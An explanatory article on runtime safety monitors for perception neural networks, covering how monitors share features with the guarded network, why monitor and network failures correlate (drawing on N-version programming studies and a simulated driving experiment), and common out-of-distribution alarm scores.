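# Perception safety monitors that share features with the network they guard

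## What is a perception monitor, and what can it share with the network it guards?

A perception monitor checks a neural network while a machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, is running. This network, called the primary network, interprets images from a camera or signals from another sensor on the machine. For each input, the monitor decides whether the rest of the machine should use the primary network's output or reject it.

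Engineers used monitors to guard machines long before neural networks, and a classic monitor can follow a simple rule, such as stopping a factory robot when a laser detects an obstacle closer than the braking distance. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain why such rules fail for cameras. A laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and nobody can write a rule about pedestrians in terms of raw pixel values. So developers usually build the monitor from data too, and many monitors compute their alarm from numbers that the primary network has already produced. Reusing these numbers takes little extra computation and gives the monitor useful information, but anything that corrupts them also corrupts the monitor's input.

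### One frame through a pedestrian detector

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use a driving simulator to create a scene in which a car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector searches each camera frame for pedestrians, and an emergency brake stops the car if a detected pedestrian overlaps a danger zone in front of it.

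The frame enters the detector as a grid of pixels, each one three numbers for red, green and blue. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. To set the weights, developers collect many images on which people have marked the objects, then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs roughly match the marks.

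Most of the layers form the backbone, which turns pixels into features. A feature is a number inside the network that tends to be large when some pattern is present in the image. Features in early layers reflect raw detail, while those in later layers reflect more of what the image shows. Training produces features that help with the task, and these may not match anything a person would name.

A smaller group of layers, the output head, turns the features into answers. Each answer from an object detector has three parts: a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system then drops every box whose score is below a threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.695 for a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft.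 Networks often attach high scores to wrong answers, even though people read the score as the network's certainty. A pedestrian the detector missed has no box, and therefore no score to check.

Next, the monitor typically computes an alarm score and raises an alarm when the score crosses the monitor's own threshold. In the simulated car, the monitor checked whether the image's contrast had dropped too low and whether the boxes in consecutive frames were consistent with each other.

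An alarm triggers a fallback action. The simulated car stops, while other systems hand control to a human driver or to a simpler controller that does not need the network. Each of these actions has drawbacks. A driver may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, so false alarms matter for safety as well as convenience.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Smoke and sun flare both make a frame look less like an ordinary training photograph. When the researchers added them separately to the simulated scene, the detector still found the pedestrian in the smoke but missed the pedestrian in the sun flare.

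Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned this difference into a pair of definitions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope of a network *f* is the set of inputs on which *f* is correct:

*D_f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer for input *x*. A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside *D_f* and on no other. The definition of OOD, by contrast, does not mention *f* at all.

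Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 93.7% of the unaltered test photographs correctly but misclassified an ordinary picture of a frog, an input that is familiar but outside the model scope. They also brightened the photographs by a factor of four, which cut accuracy to 37.9%. The network still recognised a badly washed-out cat, which is unfamiliar but inside the scope. At a factor of two, accuracy was 80.4%, and it is unclear whether those images should count as OOD, so the experimenter has to choose where to draw the boundary.

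The two ideas do coincide for new kinds of object. A network that has no "dog" class cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road.

Model scope is specific to each network. Two networks trained on the same images will fail on somewhat different sets of images, so the ideal monitor for one is not ideal for the other. A monitor that only compares the image with the training data would raise the same alarms for both. This seems to me the best reason to let a monitor use the primary network's internals.

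Many published "OOD detectors" examine the primary network's features, but unusual features can come from an unusual image or from the network mishandling a normal one. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input.

### Degrees of sharing

Monitors differ in how much they have in common with the primary network. In rough order, from most entangled to least:

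1. Output scores only. The monitor reads the confidence scores and rejects an output when, say, the largest class probability is too low. *LFA* (2026), a paper on object detectors for driving, warns that these scores are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated certainty does not match how often the network is right.
2. Internal features. The monitor reads numbers from one or more layers and compares them with values recorded on training images. A simple version stores the range that each number covered in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it.
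3. An extra head on the same backbone. Developers add a second set of output layers and train it to predict the primary network's error. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls these loss-prediction heads. The head has its own weights, but all its information about the image comes through the shared backbone.
4. A separate network with the same training data. One common choice is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it; a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. The monitor now has its own features, but a gap in the training data is a gap for both networks.
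5. A separate network with other training data. Candidates include large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give them a category of their own.
6. Another sensor. The monitor checks the primary network against a second camera or a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Ferreira and colleagues note that this works mainly for tasks with a geometric side, such as locating objects, and helps little with naming them.

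Shared-feature monitors use the guarded network's scores or features, or add an extra head to it. Separate monitors have their own network or sensor, or need no network. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that needs no network from an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges.

Real systems do not always fit on one step. Some stereo monitors run the same detector on images from two cameras and look for objects that appear in only one, so they add a sensor but keep the network. A check that boxes persist from frame to frame uses the detector's output but not its scores or features, and it will not catch a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame. It can also be hard to establish that training data are different. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) left CLIP-style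 models out of their comparison because those models had probably been trained on the public test images or similar ones.

### Why designers share

The first reason for sharing is to save computing resources. A second network needs processor time, memory and power on an embedded computer, and it has to finish before the car needs to brake. The primary network has already computed its scores and features. Feature monitors still need some extra resources, since a large network produces a great many features per frame, but score-based monitors need almost none.

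Many shared-feature monitors are also convenient because developers can attach them to a finished network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists the advantages: no retraining, no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and easy use in large deployments. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, add that leaving the network untouched preserves any certification it already has. If developers train an extra head jointly with the primary network, they lose some of these advantages, because changing the monitor then means retraining both.

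Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor with no access to the primary network has trouble anticipating that network's failures on specific inputs. They also note that developing the monitor separately brings in people with different expertise and may reduce shared bias. Internal access is popular, but how much it helps is less settled. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, which concerns how a car plans its path, points out that few studies first give a strong monitor everything observable from outside and then test whether internal access still improves its predictions.

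### What researchers have built

*GradPCA* (2025) counts more than 15,000 publications since 2021 that mention OOD detection. Most of the methods that researchers compare share something with the primary network. Of the 40 that Anthony and colleagues tested, 35 use the primary network's outputs or parameters and five are external to it. Dario and colleagues judge that most methods labelled OOD rely on internal features.

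Surveys of monitoring for robots and vehicles show a more mixed picture. Schotschneider and colleagues (2025) tabulate 16 systems, of which seven read hidden activations, the raw values from which features come. An older survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), tabulates 35 entries, of which 18 evaluate outputs, 15 examine inputs and only five inspect activations, with some entries counted twice. These figures are weak evidence of a trend because the surveys chose their papers by different rules. The 2025 survey, for instance, includes only monitors that leave the primary network unmodified.

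Most of the 16 systems target unfamiliar or maliciously altered inputs. Only three are described as catching incorrect classifications, missed objects or errors on familiar data. Object detectors, the kind of network a car needs, have also received far less attention than image classifiers. Ferreira and colleagues warn that several published methods performed unsatisfactorily in a benchmark, despite the good numbers in the original papers.

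### Measuring a monitor

Measuring how well a monitor works requires a rule for when the primary network is wrong. Dario and colleagues count a frame as wrong if the detector misses a real runway or draws a box that matches no real runway. A box matches if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.7.

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 20 of 100 frames wrong. These numbers are invented, but the runway detector's error rate was about 20%.

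| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary network wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Primary network right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Three measures are shares of all frames. Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm (12 out of 100, or 0.12). Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm (8 out of 100, or 0.08). These eight frames are the joint failures. Availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor raised an alarm (16 out of 100, or 0.16).

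Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the primary network's error rate. Coverage, the share of failures that the monitor catches, is the safety gain divided by that error rate, which here is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct frames, which is 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%. The network is still wrong on 11% of the 72 frames the system accepts, compared with 20% of all frames without a monitor.

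These figures depend on where the designer sets the alarm threshold. A more sensitive setting might catch 19 of the 20 failures (a 95% detection rate) but reject 48 of the 80 correct frames (a 60% false-alarm rate). Two monitors can be compared by their false-alarm rates when both are set to the same detection rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong frame has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct frame. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one correct frame, and if the wrong frame scores higher in 1,280 of them, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no designer would accept.

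OOD papers often report "FPR@95", the false positive rate at 95% true positives. Lu and colleagues define it with familiar inputs as the positive class, so the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and the figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts. The name regularly causes confusion because, in a safety setting, these errors are missed alarms, not false alarms.

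Scoring individual frames can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the pedestrian simulation, Guerin and colleagues ran 53 scenarios and first scored each frame, which gave a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored what happened to the car. About 15% of the scenarios involved an accident without the monitor, and the monitor prevented half of those. But the availability cost rose to 0.80, because an emergency stop ended the run, so a single early false alarm lost every frame that would have followed.

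## How much protection is lost when monitor and network fail together?

The rate of joint failures, in which the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent, is

*P*(joint failure) = *P*(network wrong) × (1 − coverage)

For the hypothetical pedestrian detector, the residual hazard is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The formula holds for any monitor because it only restates the definition of coverage. Errors arise when a developer takes the coverage figure from somewhere else.

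Coverage is the share of this network's errors, on the inputs this machine meets, that the monitor catches. Developers often have a different figure, such as the monitor's miss rate on photographs of unfamiliar objects, artificially darkened frames, or the errors of last year's network. Each of these tests has its own mix of easy and hard cases. A monitor might catch 95% of the errors in darkness and still miss most of the pedestrians that the network overlooks in daylight. If nearly all the network's errors on the road happen in daylight, putting a miss rate of 0.05 into the formula gives an answer that is far too low.

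### Easy frames and hard frames

Suppose that 90% of a car's frames are easy and 10% are hard, perhaps because of glare. These numbers are invented too.

| | Share of frames | Network's error rate | Monitor's miss rate on those errors | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy frames | 90% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard frames | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average over all frames | | 0.0109 | 0.059 | 0.0050 |

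The true joint failure rate is about 0.0050, nearly eight times the 0.00064 or so obtained by multiplying the two averages (0.0109 × 0.059). Over a million frames, that means roughly 5,000 undetected errors instead of about 640.

The hard frames cause the gap. They make up a tenth of the drive but produce 92% of the network's errors, and the monitor does worst on them. The average miss rate of 0.059 weights each kind of frame by how often the car meets it, whereas coverage weights it by how many errors the network makes there. Weighting by errors gives a miss rate of 46%, so coverage is 54% rather than the 94% that the average suggests. That protection is still worth having, but a safety case that assumed 94% would greatly overstate it.

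The same point can be written as an equation. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that the network is wrong on input *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the monitor misses the error if there is one. Writing E for the average over the inputs the machine meets,

E[*θ*(*X*) *m*(*X*)] = E[*θ*(*X*)] × E[*m*(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*(*X*), *m*(*X*))

The last term, the covariance, is positive when inputs that are hard for the network also tend to be hard for the monitor, zero when their difficulties are uncorrelated, and negative when each tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example it is about 0.0044, roughly seven times the 0.00064 from the averages.

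Negative covariance can make the monitor with the higher average miss rate the better choice. A monitor with the opposite profile would miss half of the errors on easy frames but only 1% on hard ones. Its average miss rate would be 0.451, compared with 0.059 for the other monitor. But its joint failure rate would be only 0.00055, about one-ninth of the other monitor's, because it catches nearly all the errors on hard frames, where most of the network's errors occur.

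### Why separate development does not give independent failures

Software engineers worked through this problem in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the results decides the output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. It notes that cost long confined interest mostly to safety-critical systems, but that people have begun experimenting again now that language models write extra versions cheaply.

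Redundancy was attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs, independently, they fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even teams that never communicate should not expect this. Their model considers all the programs that teams might write for a given job. *θ*(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that fail on input *x*, which later writers call the difficulty of *x*.

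Now draw two programs at random. On a fixed input, one program's failure has no bearing on the other's, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². The average over all inputs is

E[*θ*(*X*)²] = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var(*θ*(*X*))

A variance is never negative, so on average a pair of programs fails together at least as often as the product of their failure probabilities. The two rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is implausible for any real task. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

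Eckhardt and Lee use an analogy with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, even though neither coin influences the other.

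The discrepancy can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that most inputs cause no program to fail, that the worst inputs cause 10% of programs to fail, and that the average failure rate is 0.0002. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under their model. They had no data on how difficulty actually varies across inputs, so the seventeen only illustrates how large the effect could be.

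*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this literature, gives a more extreme toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability 0.0037, over a hundred times the 0.0000336 expected if they failed independently. The second program therefore removes about a third of the failures, rather than the more than 99% expected under independence.

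This version of the model allows only positive dependence, because both programs come from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised it to teams that must work differently, for instance in different programming languages. Each method of working, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>(*X*)] × E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>(*X*), *θ*<sub>B</sub>(*X*))

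If the two functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result. If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. The Littlewood–Miller model therefore gives a reason to deliberately build backups differently, rather than only keeping the teams apart.

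A monitor is closer to this case, since judging an output is a different job from producing it. But both models assume that, on any given input, one component's failure has no bearing on the other's, and a perception monitor may break that assumption. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, observe that most such models make very restrictive assumptions and fit versions developed in rigorous isolation. A shared-feature monitor is not isolated, because it works from the same features that led the network to its wrong answer. Those features may have lost the evidence of the mistake or may carry a trace of it. The monitor's miss rate on a kind of frame therefore has to be measured on frames of that kind that this network got wrong.

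### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, describes the best-known test of the independence assumption. John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, gave their students a specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

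Nine students in Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

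The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the observed number. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

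Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the totals suggest. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program written across the country in Irvine failed on all 323 as well. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so we would expect less than one shared failure by chance.

Knight and Leveson traced several of the shared mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Some parts of the problem were simply harder, and different people made mistakes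 there. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for any of these mistakes.

The results upset supporters of the technique. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming, with too few acceptance tests, too small a problem and no proper rules for communication. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA study in which the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

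In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that their programs failed less often than those in the other university experiments that reported failure rates. They describe the 200 tests as only an entry check, in addition to the students' own testing. They also say that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programs less room to differ.

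I think their best reply is that the UCLA group had counted identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, and a vote then goes wrong just as it would with identical faults. Counting identical faults therefore cannot settle whether failures are independent, and the UCLA study had not tested that. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, did test independence on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. It reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

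The critics did not show that the programs failed independently, but the technique they were defending did work to some degree. The average failure rate for a vote among three of the Knight and Leveson programs was 0.00004, about seventeen times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been near 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues stress the benefit, but add that these are averages and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. We can't infer from small programs by students how large the effect would be in an aircraft or a neural network, but they are enough to show that good components and separate authors do not guarantee independent failures.

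Developers cannot easily test whether a monitor and its network fail independently in life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels these systems need. Civil aviation, for example, allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and joint failures that rare would not show up in any feasible test.

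### Coverage belongs to the pair

N-version programming remained controversial, but few engineers objected to adding a checker, a component that inspects another's output and raises an alarm. A checker is often simpler than the program it checks because it only has to verify an answer. It also does a different job, so it plausibly has different faults. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) showed that the reliability of a program with a checker is no easier to predict than the reliability of two versions of the program.

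A checker typically receives both the input and the primary program's output. If a developer replaces the primary program, the checker has to check different outputs, even if the inputs stay the same. Coverage therefore describes the checker and the primary program together, and a coverage figure is incomplete unless the developer also states which program the checker was checking and in what conditions.

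Popov and Strigini also identify an easy mistake in estimating coverage. A tester sorts the inputs into classes, measures coverage in each class, and averages the results according to how often each class occurs. For the easy and hard frames above, this gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, when true coverage is 0.54. The average should weight each class by its share of the errors, so it is wrong even though the per-class coverages and class frequencies are correct. The tester generally doesn't know the sign of the covariance, and so can't treat the result as an upper or lower bound.

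Tests with planted faults have a related problem. Real failures may be too rare to count, so engineers create artificial ones and see what share the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept this method for computer errors caused by cosmic rays. A stronger beam with the same mix of radiation produces the same kinds of faults more often, so coverage in the laboratory should be close to coverage in service, as long as the faults do not come so fast that they overlap. This reasoning does not extend to design faults, because the bugs an experimenter thinks of may be nothing like the program's real bugs. In principle, coverage of the real ones could be anything from 0 to 1.

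Perception has an obvious counterpart to planted faults. A developer can add synthetic fog, noise or glare to test frames until the network starts making mistakes, and then count the alarms. This is a good way to find weaknesses in the monitor, and it quickly yields plenty of errors. To use the resulting coverage in the joint-failure formula, though, the developer would need some reason to believe that the monitor finds synthetic errors about as easy to catch as the ones the network makes on ordinary roads. (How many real errors it takes to measure coverage directly is a matter for the later discussion of testing.)

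In this model, making the primary program more reliable can also make the whole system less reliable. Popov and Strigini describe a programmer who fixes a bug whose effects the checker always caught, but introduces a rarer bug that the checker cannot detect. The program now fails less often, but more of its failures go undetected. An improvement is sure to help only if it corrects some failures without adding any new ones. Retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this, because it changes many weights at once.

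### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They were worried about a convenient shortcut in testing. Manufacturers keep retraining their driving software on fleet data, and they could measure the monitor's coverage once, then multiply its miss rate by each new version's failure rate. That would take far less testing than measuring the complete vehicle's accident rate after every update.

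The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. A single neural network, the controller, handled everything from perception to steering and speed. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, and the researchers saved it at five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5. The monitor therefore guarded a whole driver rather than just a perception network, and a joint failure was a crash that the monitor did not prevent.

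By the usual standards of engineering, the monitor was about as separate from the controller as a monitor can be. It used no machine learning. It used two consecutive LiDAR scans to locate objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it braked if the car was about to get too close to stop in time. The controller did not use LiDAR, and the monitor did not read the controller's features or confidence scores. The monitor stayed the same throughout the experiment.

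Each controller ran 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each route had its own starting point and passed through 15 other locations. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each trip lasted until the car crashed or reached its destination.

To measure coverage, the researchers recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor running but able to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the replay would not have shown whether the monitor could prevent the crash. Coverage was the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number the controller caused without it.

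The comparison between C2 and C5, the two best controllers, gave the surprising result:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone (C2 → C5) | Coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
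| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 drove better than C2 on its own but crashed more often than C2 when each was paired with the monitor. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for C2 to 0.174 for C5. A prediction that assumed the coverage measured with C2 still held for C5 would have been 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

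Over 100 kilometres in the default traffic, C2 alone would have crashed 50 times, and the monitor would have prevented 38 of those crashes, leaving 12. C5 alone would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor would have prevented 16 or 17 of those, leaving 12 or 13. The extra training eliminated 21 crashes, but in effect the monitor was already preventing all of them. For the car to become any safer, coverage with C5 would have had to stay above about 0.59, but it fell to 0.57.

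This happened even though the monitor and controller shared no component that could fail. The controller had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to intervene, and the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor too. In terms of the covariance formula, training shifted the controller's errors towards situations where the monitor's miss rate was high. Separate sensors and features do not prevent this, because the monitor and controller still encounter the same traffic.

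Some of the lost coverage may not have been a failure of perception. Terrosi and colleagues count a crash against the monitor if it missed the obstacle, but also if it detected the obstacle and braked and the car still hit something. Their coverage figures do not separate the two cases. If most of C5's remaining crashes involved obstacles that appeared too late for any brakes to stop the car, a monitor with better detection would not have prevented many of them.

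The evidence for the rise in crashes is also weaker than the evidence for the fall in coverage. Crashes rose by only about 4% in default traffic and by at most 18%, with twice as many vehicles. All five controllers came from the same training run, so it is hard to tell how often another run would give the same result. C3 drove worse than C2 and also had lower coverage, so lower coverage did not always come with better driving. If the starting point is C1, which crashed about once per kilometre without the monitor, training up to C5 made the car with the monitor safer at all four traffic levels.

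Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect can occur, so no one making a safety argument should assume that it won't. They do not offer their figures as estimates for real vehicles, and they say the experiment does not show whether the effect is common or rare. Their car was immature and very unsafe, which let them collect more crashes than a real product would ever produce. Their method also excluded accidents caused by the monitor itself, such as another car rear-ending one that brakes for no reason.

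They advise assessing the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. This takes a lot of work and removes much of the appeal of a simple, permanent monitor that engineers verify once. The advice seems at least as important for a perception network. Retraining changes which frames the network gets wrong, just as it changed the controller's failures, and if the monitor uses the network's features, retraining also changes the monitor's input.

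## How do monitors turn the network's features and confidence into an alarm?

Most shared-feature monitors work in two stages. Before the machine goes into service, developers run familiar images through the finished network and store a summary of the numbers it produces. Then, for each new frame, the monitor compares the network's numbers with that summary to compute an alarm score. If developers retrain the network, they have to repeat the first stage, because the stored summary describes the old network.

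The methods differ mainly in which numbers they use. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers, which give each image one label out of *K* classes. Just before its output, a classifier holds a list of features, *z*. From these, its last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit:

*l<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *z* + *b<sub>k</sub>*

where *w<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are stored weights for class *k*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

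*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*l<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*l<sub>j</sub>*)

### Scores from the output

The simplest alarm score is the largest of these probabilities, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and used it to look for both wrong answers and OOD images. Developers only have to fit the threshold.

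Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 2, −8 and −8, although the second set contains much weaker evidence for every class. Networks can also be confident about images that have nothing to do with their task. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability above 0.95.

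One remedy is to use the largest logit itself. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that this beat earlier methods on every large-scale task they tried. A review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), still calls it a strong baseline.

The energy score combines all the logits:

*E* = −*T* log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*l<sub>k</sub>* / *T*)

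*T* is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Energy is low when at least one logit is high, so the monitor raises an alarm when energy is too high. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out how it relates to softmax when *T* = 1:

log(max *p<sub>k</sub>*) = *E* + max *l<sub>k</sub>*

Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. The softmax score therefore loses information that each term carries alone. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

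With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images when it used softmax and 33% when it used energy, averaged over six collections. But the advantage depends on the network. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, compared the two scores on two common network designs trained on CIFAR-10. Energy had a higher AUROC than softmax on DenseNet-100 (93.8% against 91.9%) but a lower one on ResNet-18 (89.0% against 90.8%).

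### Distances between features

Another approach checks whether a frame's features lie near those of the training images. For a single feature, the monitor could measure how many standard deviations the value is from the training average. But checking features one at a time misses unusual combinations. For example, a height of 1.9 metres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each unremarkable but rarely occur together.

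The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute two things beforehand: the mean feature vector *μ<sub>c</sub>* of each class, and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around those means. For each frame, the monitor computes the squared distance to the nearest class:

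*M* = min<sub>c</sub> (*z* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

A large distance triggers an alarm. On a CIFAR-10 network, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this distance caught 55% of house-number pictures, compared with 32% for softmax. Two refinements raised the figure to 96%. One combines distances from several layers, using weights learned on validation images. The other changes each image slightly to reduce its distance, which requires extra computation on every frame.

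Researchers are still improving the Mahalanobis distance method. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) first scales every feature vector to length 1, which brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution that the method assumes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of the distances across classes, because a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar one is often fairly far from every class. Gul and colleagues drop the covariance matrix and measure the angle between a frame's features and the class means at several layers. On ResNet-18, this gave an AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance.

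*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. Its monitor stores the feature vector of every training image, scaled to length 1. For each frame, it measures the distance from the frame's feature vector to the *k*-th nearest stored vector and raises an alarm if this distance is too large. The paper uses *k* = 50 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With 512 features per image, the monitor stores 25.6 million numbers, compared with about 270,000 for the Mahalanobis method on the same network.

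On average, the nearest-neighbour monitor wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis monitor 38%, although the Mahalanobis monitor did better on three of the five collections. It accepted 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour monitor, but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48%.

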